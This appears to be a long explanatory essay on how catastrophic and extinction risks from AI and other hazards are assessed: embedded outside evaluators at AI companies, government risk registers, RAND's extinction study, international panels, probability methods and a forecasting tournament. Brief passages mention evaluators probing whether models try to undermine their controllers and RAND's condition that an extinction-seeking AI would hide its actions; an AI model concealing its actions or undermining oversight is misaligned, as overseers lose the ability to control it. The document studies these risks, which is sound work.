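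The terms for METR look much better. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except to user data, legal material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can ask for redactions within categories fixed in advance.

OpenAI's progress was rougher. In October it dismissed three employees for, it said, mishandling sensitive information. Two of them told the public that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November it announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

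- Apollo Research, whose staff will look for signs that models try to undermine the people controlling them.
- METR, which will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and its monitoring.
- Transluce, which will review OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire, which will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

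The teams are small and have little time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on the same subject, including on training meant to stop models from scheming.

The access is also narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others,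 that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

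By late November, one company had largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, and the other had made a limited start with four. No federal law required either company to do this. California had meanwhile sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which an embedded evaluator cannot do.

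### Two governments, two methods

Government assessments start from the hazard, and AI is only one of many they cover. In the United States, RAND's 2024 assessment drew on published research and covered six hazards, including whether the risk from each would change over the next decade. The 2022 Act that required it defines a global catastrophe as an event serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" across the world, without setting a number of deaths (quoted in Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*).

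The British government keeps its full National Security Risk Assessment secret but publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For the 2023 edition, departments wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of 89 risks. Officials, with advice from outside experts, then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. They looked two years ahead for deliberate attacks and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards.

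This method is good for comparing a flood with a cyber attack but nearly useless for assessing extinction risk. The highest impact score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people in Britain and one that killed everybody on Earth would both get a 5. The scenarios also leave out highly unlikely versions of each risk, and human extinction is about as extreme as a version could be. The 2023 register did not score AI in the grid because the government classed it as a "chronic" risk that builds up over time.

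The British and American approaches are narrow in different ways. British departments draw on flood engineers, epidemiologists, police and intelligence staff, most of whom would never appear in a count of papers on existential risk, but they don't ask about extinction. RAND's team did ask about it, but relied on published literature, which for AI was largely written by the people the critics find too alike. An assessment could in principle combine the British range of experts with RAND's focus on extinction. *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats the 2022 Act as a model for such work but argues that no government yet studies these risks systematically.

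### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 another RAND team published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers started with human extinction and asked how AI could cause it, whereas companies start with a model and ask what it can do. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

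Extinction is a demanding standard, since a pathogen that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The researchers thought a single nuclear winter was also unlikely to kill everyone. Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the researchers accept that someone who mass-produced gases with an extreme warming effect could make the Earth uninhabitable, which they call "a true extinction threat". They could not see what AI would contribute to this. They also judged that nobody could do it by accident, so an AI system would have to aim for extinction and hide its actions from people.

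The method gives conditions that others can check, such as whether a model conceals what it is doing, rather than a probability. These conditions connect with the company tests better than a bare percentage would. However, failing to think of a convincing route to extinction is only modest evidence that there isn't one, particularly if the route would depend on a system more capable than the people looking for it. The researchers acknowledge that a capable adversary might combine several methods, which scenarios built around a single method do not capture.

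One of the researchers, writing about the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, said that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than "AI doom". If surveys on AI risk attract worried volunteers, a sceptic's attempt at the same question adds something that another survey would not, though a sceptic may also stop looking for scenarios sooner.

### Two international panels

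The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers control the text. The UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models such as Astra, hosts the secretariat.

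Under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, the United Nations fills its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through an open call. The Secretary-General recommends 40 of the candidates, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and Britain can therefore together hold at most four of the 40 seats, or 10%, compared with their share of around 60% in the academic literature.

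The UN panel is, by design, much broader in nationality than the academic field. The *International AI Safety Report* gives many governments a chance to object, but its chair selects the group that writes it. The UN panel's selection rules do less to ensure a range of disciplines. The UN calls for a balance of expertise but sets no quota, so the panel could meet every fixed requirement with 40 computer scientists from 20 countries. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, which excludes nuclear command, one of the more obvious ways AI could contribute to a global disaster.

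Neither panel runs its own tests of frontier models on any significant scale. They review existing research, and for the newest models much of it is system cards and reports from METR, SecureBio and the UK institute. A member from Kenya or Brazil can question how a company interpreted its results or ask why nobody studied some other danger, and both are real gains. But even if all 40 members agreed that Astra's biological abilities fall below the Critical threshold, they could still be relying on the same 14 experts' judgment of where that threshold lies.

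## Which methods produce the probabilities?

Published probabilities of extinction come mostly from individual researchers and small teams, whose methods range from counting past volcanic eruptions to giving a considered opinion. Neither the companies' tests nor Britain's risk register produces such a probability. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 of the published claims, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and graded the methods behind them.

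The methods were judged on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is. The second criterion is how well it handles uncertainty, including whether its users report how unsure they are. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out, and utility is whether the result helps anyone choose a policy. Many of the collected claims concern the collapse of civilisation or some lesser catastrophe, and some give the chance of an event without saying how bad it would be. A figure in the collection may therefore be the chance of a nuclear war, which is much higher than the chance of a nuclear war that kills everyone.

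### What the field relies on

The review numbers its sources from 1 to 66, and its notes link 54 of those numbers to a method.

| Method | Sources | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from past events, and simple models | 25 | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | 9 | High | High | Very low | High |
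| Surveys that average expert opinion | 8 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| One person's judgement | 5 | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Abstract arguments about humanity's place in history | 2 | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Fault trees | 2 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured elicitation, in which experts discuss and revise | 2 | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
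| Prediction markets | 1 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | 0 | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Averages that give some experts more weight | 0 | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |

Extrapolation and simple models would still be the most common methods even if all 12 remaining sources used the same rival method. But these methods need data on past events, so they mostly cover asteroids, eruptions, pandemics, solar storms and nuclear war. Every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion, compared with 45% of sources overall. AI, which many in the field consider the most serious hazard, therefore has the least varied evidence. Five of the eight survey entries come from a single survey, which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran in 2008 and the review lists under five headings.

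Ease of use explains much of this pattern. The three methods rated High for accessibility account for 32 of the 54 sources. In his reply to the review, as summarised by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), Seth Baum points out that methods with better results tend to be harder to use. Weighted averages are an exception, since they are hard to use and still score badly. A field of small, poorly equipped teams would probably rely on weak methods whatever its members believed, so larger projects might help more than a change of outlook.

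Limited resources don't excuse every poor estimate, though. Beard and colleagues found researchers repeating poor estimates when better ones were available. One widely cited figure for very large eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Asking a volcanologist about the figure would take little effort.

The table's grades are better read as the informed opinions of three people than as measurements, and they have changed. An earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), gave extrapolation a High for rigour. Two years later it got a Low, and the grade for how one person's judgement handles uncertainty fell from High to Very Low. New definitions explain part of the change. In 2018 rigour meant roughly how arbitrary an estimate was, whereas in 2020 it also covered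 the range of evidence and expertise a method could take in.

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) were harsher in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, concluding that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. They compared seven methods on nine criteria, including effort, transparency and accuracy in other contexts, and advised researchers to combine them by showing a panel of experts the results of every method before asking for an overall estimate. Beard and colleagues objected that this would blend distinct perspectives and lose insight. Their objection is reasonable, because experts who have all just read the same numbers are likely to make similar errors. But someone eventually has to reconcile the methods' results, which can differ widely.

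### What survival so far can show

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this fact to work out how high the natural risk of extinction could be.

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 every year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be (1 − 1/14,000)^200,000, or about e^−14.3, which is less than one in a million. Since humanity did survive that long, the true risk is almost certainly lower. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given humanity about a 10% chance of surviving, so the survival record is much weaker evidence against it.

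This method is attractive because nobody has to list the hazards. The record covers every natural danger humanity has faced, including any that no researcher has thought of. The method also requires no expert opinion about how a catastrophe would unfold.

Cremer and Kemp quote the 1-in-14,000 bound beside an estimate per century without saying that the bound is annual. Over a century it comes to about 0.7%, a hundred times higher than readers might think if they assume the bound is also per century. Cremer and Kemp also caution that the calculation assumes people in the Palaeolithic were exactly as vulnerable as people today. People today could be less vulnerable because there are billions of them, spread across every continent, or more vulnerable because most of them depend on farms and trade that a catastrophe could disrupt.

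Another difficulty is that, however dangerous the past was, anyone alive to calculate the risk belongs to a species that survived it. Researchers call the resulting gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow". For asteroids, one way around it is to count craters on the Moon, which would be there whether or not humans had survived.

The method does not help with new technologies, because the record is too short. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, extinction would require events that are either historically very improbable or unprecedented. Survival is evidence only about the improbable ones. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 81 years. If they had carried a 1 in 35 risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had about a 10% chance of reaching 2026. The calculation that makes an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 look doubtful for natural hazards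 therefore cannot rule out a nuclear risk about 2,500 times higher. For an AI system that nobody has built yet, there are no years of survival to count, so the method cannot rule out any level of risk.

The "doomsday argument" tries to predict humanity's future from its position in time. In 1993, the physicist Richard Gott reasoned that if the present is a random moment in human history, there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5%, in which case humanity has at most about 5,100 years left. On the same assumption, the chance of extinction in the next century is about 0.05%. Another version of the argument, published in 2016, gave 20%, 400 times as high. Beard and colleagues still see a use for such arguments, because anyone who updates a belief on evidence needs a belief to start from. When evidence is scarce, however, that starting belief has a large effect on the final answer.

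### Chains of events and fault trees

An engineer who draws a fault tree starts with a failure, such as a reactor meltdown, and works backwards through the conditions that could cause it. If several conditions must all hold, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one would be enough, the engineer adds the probabilities and subtracts any overlap.

Modest disagreements about individual probabilities compound when the probabilities are multiplied, as with the links between Astra's test results and extinction. In a made-up example, a catastrophe requires three conditions. The first has a probability of 10%, the second has a probability of 20% if the first holds, and the third has a probability of 5% if both others do. Multiplying them gives 0.1%. Another analyst who thinks each number should be three times as high (30%, 60% and 15%) gets 2.7%, which is 27 times the original answer.

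Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of the risk of nuclear war is a simple chain of this kind. Rowe and Beard set out its steps:

- Three events in 50 years could have started a crisis like the one over missiles in Cuba, which makes 6% a year.
- One of the three did become such a crisis, so the next number is 1/3.
- The chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is 10% to 50%, based on estimates by people who took part in the Cuban crisis.
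- The chance that this leads to full-scale war is also 10% to 50%, based on the personal estimates of President Kennedy and Robert McNamara, his defence secretary.

Multiplied together, these give an annual risk of between 0.02% and 0.5%.

Rowe and Beard suspect that Hellman left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 because he did not want to seem alarmist, but adding them would not change his answer. With five possible starting events, the rate of such events rises to 10% a year and the chance that one leads to a crisis like Cuba's falls to 1/5, so the product is still 2% a year. Together, the first two steps amount to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. The opinions in the last two steps affect the result much more. Some participants had put the chance of nuclear use as low as 1%, but Hellman raised this to 10% because they had not known about Soviet battlefield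 nuclear weapons. That adjustment seems reasonable, and it made the bottom of his range ten times higher.

In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a more detailed fault tree for an accidental war between the United States and Russia. They were 90% confident that the annual probability lay between 0.001% and 7%. They took the frequency of crises from Hellman, using 2% a year as the most likely value and 6% as the highest. The choice of starting events does matter here, because the 6% comes from counting three of them. Because their estimate and Hellman's count the same crises, the two are not independent evidence.

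The strongest challenge to trust in methods is a dispute over laboratory research on influenza. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on creating new strains that might cause a pandemic, multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then spreads around the world. They estimated the first at about 1% per full-time worker per year, based on past accidents, and the second at 5% to 60%, based on models. This gave a risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year.

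Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does this kind of research, used the same model. He argued that the accident record did not reflect the safety measures in the laboratories concerned, and he reduced the numbers to account for each one. He did not know how much one measure helped, so he assumed it cut the risk by a factor of at least ten. His final estimate of the risk was at most 3 in a trillion. Beard and colleagues put the gap between the two sides' estimates at a factor of more than ten million.

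Both sides used the same method, so the method does not explain their disagreement, and each reached an answer that suited its policy. Fouchier seems too confident in his reductions, because multiplying them assumes that the safety measures fail independently, while a careless laboratory might neglect several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on accidents in laboratories that may have been less careful than Fouchier's. A third method might not have settled the disagreement. An assessor with no stake in the research who checked each input would probably have helped more.

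Fault trees for AI are based on fewer facts. Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used one in 2017 to interpret disagreements among experts about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hellman could count one real crisis, but there is no comparable count of AI systems that have tried to take over. Yampolskiy has also looked for patterns in past AI failures, but did not derive a probability from them. Tests like those on GPT-6 Astra can inform some branches of such a tree, but the rest have to be based on opinion.

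A Bayesian network would represent the problem better, because it allows one part of a system to affect several others, but it needs many more numbers. If an event has three possible causes, each either present or absent, the modeller needs a probability for each of the eight combinations. With five causes there are 32. When there is little evidence, most of these numbers have to come from the modeller's assumptions. Beard and colleagues found that nobody had yet used the method directly on existential risk.

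### Simulations

Simulation replaces a single multiplication with many trial runs. Researchers write rules for how a system changes, such as who infects whom or how the atmosphere warms. They then run the model repeatedly, each time choosing new values for the uncertain inputs from a plausible range. The share of runs that cross some threshold is the estimated probability. In the influenza dispute, a simulation of one infected worker gave a 10% to 20% chance that the virus would escape control, compared with 5% to 60% from simpler models.

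Adapted scientific models get the highest grades in the review, but their builders rarely designed them to study human extinction. Researchers mostly use climate models to study less extreme outcomes, so a run that shows a catastrophe appears as an outlier, and they disagree about whether it is a warning or a fault in the model. Some analysts "correct" a climate model's output where they think it is wrong, which makes the result depend partly on their own judgement.

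A model may also estimate how likely a hazard is without estimating how likely it is to cause extinction. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged it very unlikely, meaning a probability of 0% to 10%, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by more than six degrees Celsius. Climate science can support that judgment, but it can't establish how many people would survive the warming.

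The most thorough adaptations came from outside existential risk studies, including work by Veerabhadran Ramanathan on climate and Nita Madhav on influenza. The highest-graded method therefore comes largely from specialists whom a count of the field's own publications would tend to miss, though Beard and colleagues suggest that such researchers may understand less about existential risk in particular.

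### How bad is bad enough?

Any probability of an existential catastrophe combines the chance that an event happens with the chance that it is severe enough to count. According to GCRI's summary, Baum stresses in his reply that researchers have to study both. The threshold for severity was the collapse of civilisation in the review and extinction in other studies.

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation shows how much the threshold can matter. They gave a 5% chance, within 100 years, of a nuclear war that could set off a slide into collapse, and a 0.005% chance of one that ended in extinction or a collapse without recovery. Their figures for a global pandemic were 5% and 0.0001%. By these estimates, about one in 1,000 such wars and one in 50,000 such pandemics would have the worst outcome. The gap between those fractions matters a great deal,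 but the report gives no transparent method for deriving either.

The second probability, the chance that a disaster becomes an existential catastrophe, often has less evidence behind it. In 2017 Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the existential risk from research on dangerous pathogens. They began with a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in an American laboratory starts a pandemic. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. They had some data up to this point, but then they assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, which they called a conservative guess. Their final estimate was between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year. A guess of one in 100 would have made it a hundred times higher with the same laboratory data.

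Their paper also allows a rare comparison of different methods on roughly the same danger. Besides the laboratory figure, they derived an annual risk of 1.4 in a million from terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, and 0.5 in a million from biological warfare. If the laboratory risk is at the top of its range, the three add up to 2.7 in a million a year, or about 0.02% by 2100. They also cited the 2008 survey, whose median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, about 90 times the combined figure.

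Comparing the two figures is about as close as existing research offers to a direct test of whether the choice of method matters, and the comparison suggests that it does. Researchers who relied only on the survey would have good reason to treat engineered pandemics as a leading threat to humanity, but they might not if they relied only on the models. The two figures do not cover exactly the same events, however, and the models may have left out routes to disaster that the survey's respondents had in mind.

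### Ord's one in six

The best-known estimate in the field is one person's judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share human values, at 1 in 10. He weighed the evidence on each hazard and stated his degree of belief. Cremer and Kemp note that the media have repeatedly reported the 1 in 6 as the risk of extinction, although Ord's definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction.

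Ord's total of 1 in 6 depends heavily on his figure for AI, which is 1 in 10. If the hazards are independent, everything else adds up to a risk of about 7%. Changing only the AI figure to 1 in 100 would lower the total to about 1 in 12. Roughly half of the most quoted number in the field therefore comes from a single judgement about a technology with no record of catastrophes to examine.

Cremer and Kemp say that Ord's AI estimate relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, and that such a survey is a doubtful guide to whether AI is an existential risk. This is half right, because surveys support only one of the two probabilities behind the estimate. Ord starts from what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that AI has about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. Surveys are the main evidence for that view. For the chance of catastrophe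 to be 1 in 10, the risk once such AI exists has to be about 1 in 5, and Ord bases that figure on his own reading of how hard it would be to align AI with human values. Better surveys would mainly improve the first probability.

Other prominent people have given higher figures. Bostrom put the risk of existential catastrophe above 1 in 4, and the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at 1 in 2. These estimates use different definitions and periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. They also aren't three independent estimates, since Ord and Bostrom worked at the same institute in Oxford for years.

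Beard and colleagues are more disappointed by how carelessly people use individual judgement than by its use. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how sure they should be, but few assessors report having had any. Few assessors also list their pieces of evidence and say how much each one affected their estimate, which would let a critic reject one without discarding the rest. Incentives may be partly to blame, because an audience often accepts a famous person's number more readily than a group's.

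### Whether to give a number at all

Cremer and Kemp think that numbers like Ord's give a false sense of certainty. Nobody knows how to check their accuracy, and non-specialists tend to assume that a number has a scientific basis. The harm grows when someone multiplies the probability by the value of the future. A low estimate of how many people could yet live on Earth is 10^16. With that estimate, an error of one in a million in the probability would change the result by 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive.

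The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a probability still act on one. A government that spends more on asteroids than on pandemics has compared the two risks, and critics can't examine the comparison if nobody writes it down. Beard and colleagues argue that people need numbers to set priorities and to weigh one risk against another, for instance when a technology could both cause harm and prevent it. They add that anyone who states a degree of belief should give reasons, which others can then challenge.

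The strength of this reply depends on what the assessor publishes. Hellman's estimate rests partly on opinion, but a reader can examine its steps, find that two of them reduce to one fact, and argue about the other two. A reader given only "1 in 6" has much less to argue with. The case for publishing numbers therefore mostly supports showing how they were derived.

Some decisions do not need a number. According to GCRI's summary, Baum argues that quantifying a risk matters only if it could change what someone does. If a measure reduces the risk and has no downside, it is worth taking however small the risk is. Decision-makers also often ignore the final figure and learn more from the analysis behind it. This is sensible, but it helps least when reducing the risk has a serious downside. A ban on certain influenza experiments, for example, would hinder research. It might be overdue if the risk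 were 0.6% per worker per year, but it would be pointless if the risk were 3 in a trillion. The people deciding would need to know the risk, and experts had given them both of these estimates.

Probability estimates can also have uses for which accuracy matters less. Rowe and Beard distinguish between predicting an event, ranking risks and getting different groups to work together. A rough order of size is enough for ranking. For cooperation, a figure that everyone accepts may be more useful than a more accurate one that people dispute. In 2011 Hellman published an estimate of 10% for the risk of nuclear war over the next century, which Rowe and Beard interpret as a deliberately low figure that countries could unite around. But the bottom of his 2008 range compounds to only about 2% over a century, so he may not have gone as low as they suggest. Figures chosen for ranking or cooperation cause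 problems when later writers treat them as predictions.

Giving a range is more honest, but readers often misuse ranges too. Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers and journalists tend to turn them into a single number. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's range of 0.001% to 7% could become 3.5% if reduced to its arithmetic mean, or about 0.08% if reduced to its geometric mean. Officials may also conclude from so wide a range that nobody knows anything and they can ignore the risk. Rowe and Beard seem right to conclude the opposite, because if the evidence can't rule out a 7% annual chance of nuclear war, that is a reason to pay attention.

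They recommend the IPCC's practice of judging probability and confidence separately. Probability is expressed in words with fixed meanings, so "likely" always means 66% to 100%. Confidence in that probability is based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. An assessor could then give a low risk from asteroids with high confidence and a much higher risk from AI with low confidence, whereas percentages alone would not show the difference in confidence.

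Concern about reputation limits what experts will publish. Beard and colleagues think researchers leave out their doubts because doubt looks weak, and leave out their reasoning because it gives critics something to attack. Some specialists prefer not to take part at all. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, they at first disputed that it could happen. After he took them through what such a disease would need to be like, all but one accepted that it was possible, and they reached a reasonable consensus. They still refused to let him quote them because they feared it would damage their reputations. Published probabilities therefore come disproportionately from people willing to be publicly associated with them, who may not be the people who know most about the hazard.

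## Do different groups of experts agree?

Experts disagree widely about how likely extinction is. Since 2022, several projects have put the question to different groups, whose median answers have typically differed by a factor of six to eight. Where the organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed, the factor was more than a hundred. But the groups may not have reached their answers independently, because a few organisations ran most of these projects, recruited partly through the same networks and often asked similar questions.

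### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest comparison from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled the cases they disagreed on.

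The participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the teams so that each group could try to persuade the other. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

Rewarding accuracy about 2100 was harder. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues (2022) proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters give their own probability and also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They score better the closer their predictions are to the others' actual answers. The tournament used this method for every question about the years after 2030.

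The institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The 3% figure comes from only 29 AI experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For extinction, however, the ratio between the groups' estimates was almost as large for nuclear war as for AI, even though the expert medians for the two hazards came from different experts. The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. Much of the disagreement therefore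 probably has little to do with AI in particular. Some people are more willing than others to believe that something could kill everyone, and the experts included more of them.

Further evidence comes from a survey after the tournament, in which the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times as high, so most of the relative gap remained.

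Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, also reports the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction from pathogens, which were 0.01% for engineered ones and 0.0018% for natural ones. They therefore rated nuclear war about seven times more likely than an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord had put engineered pandemics far above nuclear war. The institute asked about pathogens only in the later survey, because its funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information. This is a documented case of funders affecting what an assessment covered, though nothing suggests that they wanted a particular answer. As a result, the participants never debated engineered pathogens as they did AI.

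Despite the gap, the groups largely agreed about priorities. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the hazards, both gave AI the largest share. But when the institute asked participants in the survey after the tournament to allocate $50 billion from scratch, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. People can evidently disagree about a probability by a factor of eight and still recommend much the same next step, perhaps because they think the hazard gets too little money.

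### Why so few people changed their minds

Neither group changed the other's views much during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, particularly on long-term questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

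Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, they complained of slow written exchanges, hasty notes and mostly anonymous teammates. One said feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had participants try to persuade each other on too many questions (59), and he noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants, so his account is weak evidence about the expert group as a whole, but it raises the possibility that some of the "AI experts" knew the debate about AI better than the technology.

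Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other people's answers, than the experts did. Within both groups, the people with the best scores gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for AI extinction was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the future, the low estimates deserve more weight.

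Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know each other well. Reciprocal scoring could therefore reward the closeness that makes a group's agreement less informative.

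### Who took part

The organisers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited readers to register their interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk. The tournament's full report, quoted under the post, says that the sample "drew heavily" from the effective altruism community and that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup.

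Attending a meetup doesn't mean someone shares the movement's views. Still, a difference that large makes it hard to tell whether the experts were more worried because of their expertise or their social ties. The comparison would be more informative if it separated experts who had attended a meetup from those who had not.

The experts don't seem to have just repeated the view of nuclear risk common in effective altruism. People in that community usually rate the risk from nuclear war well below the risks from AI and engineered pandemics, but the experts' figure for nuclear war was more than five times Ord's, even though Ord's covered a broader set of outcomes.

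Participants also selected themselves by choosing whether to stay in the tournament. According to another comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suggested that superforecasters already enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby, while an academic has to be unusually open to odd projects to spend months on one. If people who are open to odd projects are also more open to arguments about the end of the world, dropout would have raised the experts' median. Nobody has shown this link, but the dropout rate alone makes it doubtful that the remaining experts represent their professions.

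Other skilled forecasters disagreed with the superforecasters. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity this century at about 30%, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The tournament's superforecasters gave 9% for a similar question. The blog suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk. If so, a person's community may affect their estimate as much as whether they are a forecaster or an expert.

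### What the short-term results can show

Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. The organisers scored 38 of them, on AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

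The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

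The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The most accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction, so their accuracy doesn't help outsiders decide which view to trust. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Part of the reason is that people who disagreed about 2100 often expected the same things in the next few years, so the outcomes were not evidence for one view over another.

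The superforecasters' mistakes about AI give some reason to raise their estimate, but their own answers limit how far. Even assuming AGI by 2070, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1%. Anyone who thinks the risk is much higher has to argue that the superforecasters misjudged what would happen after AGI arrived, and AI's performance in a maths competition provides little evidence about that.

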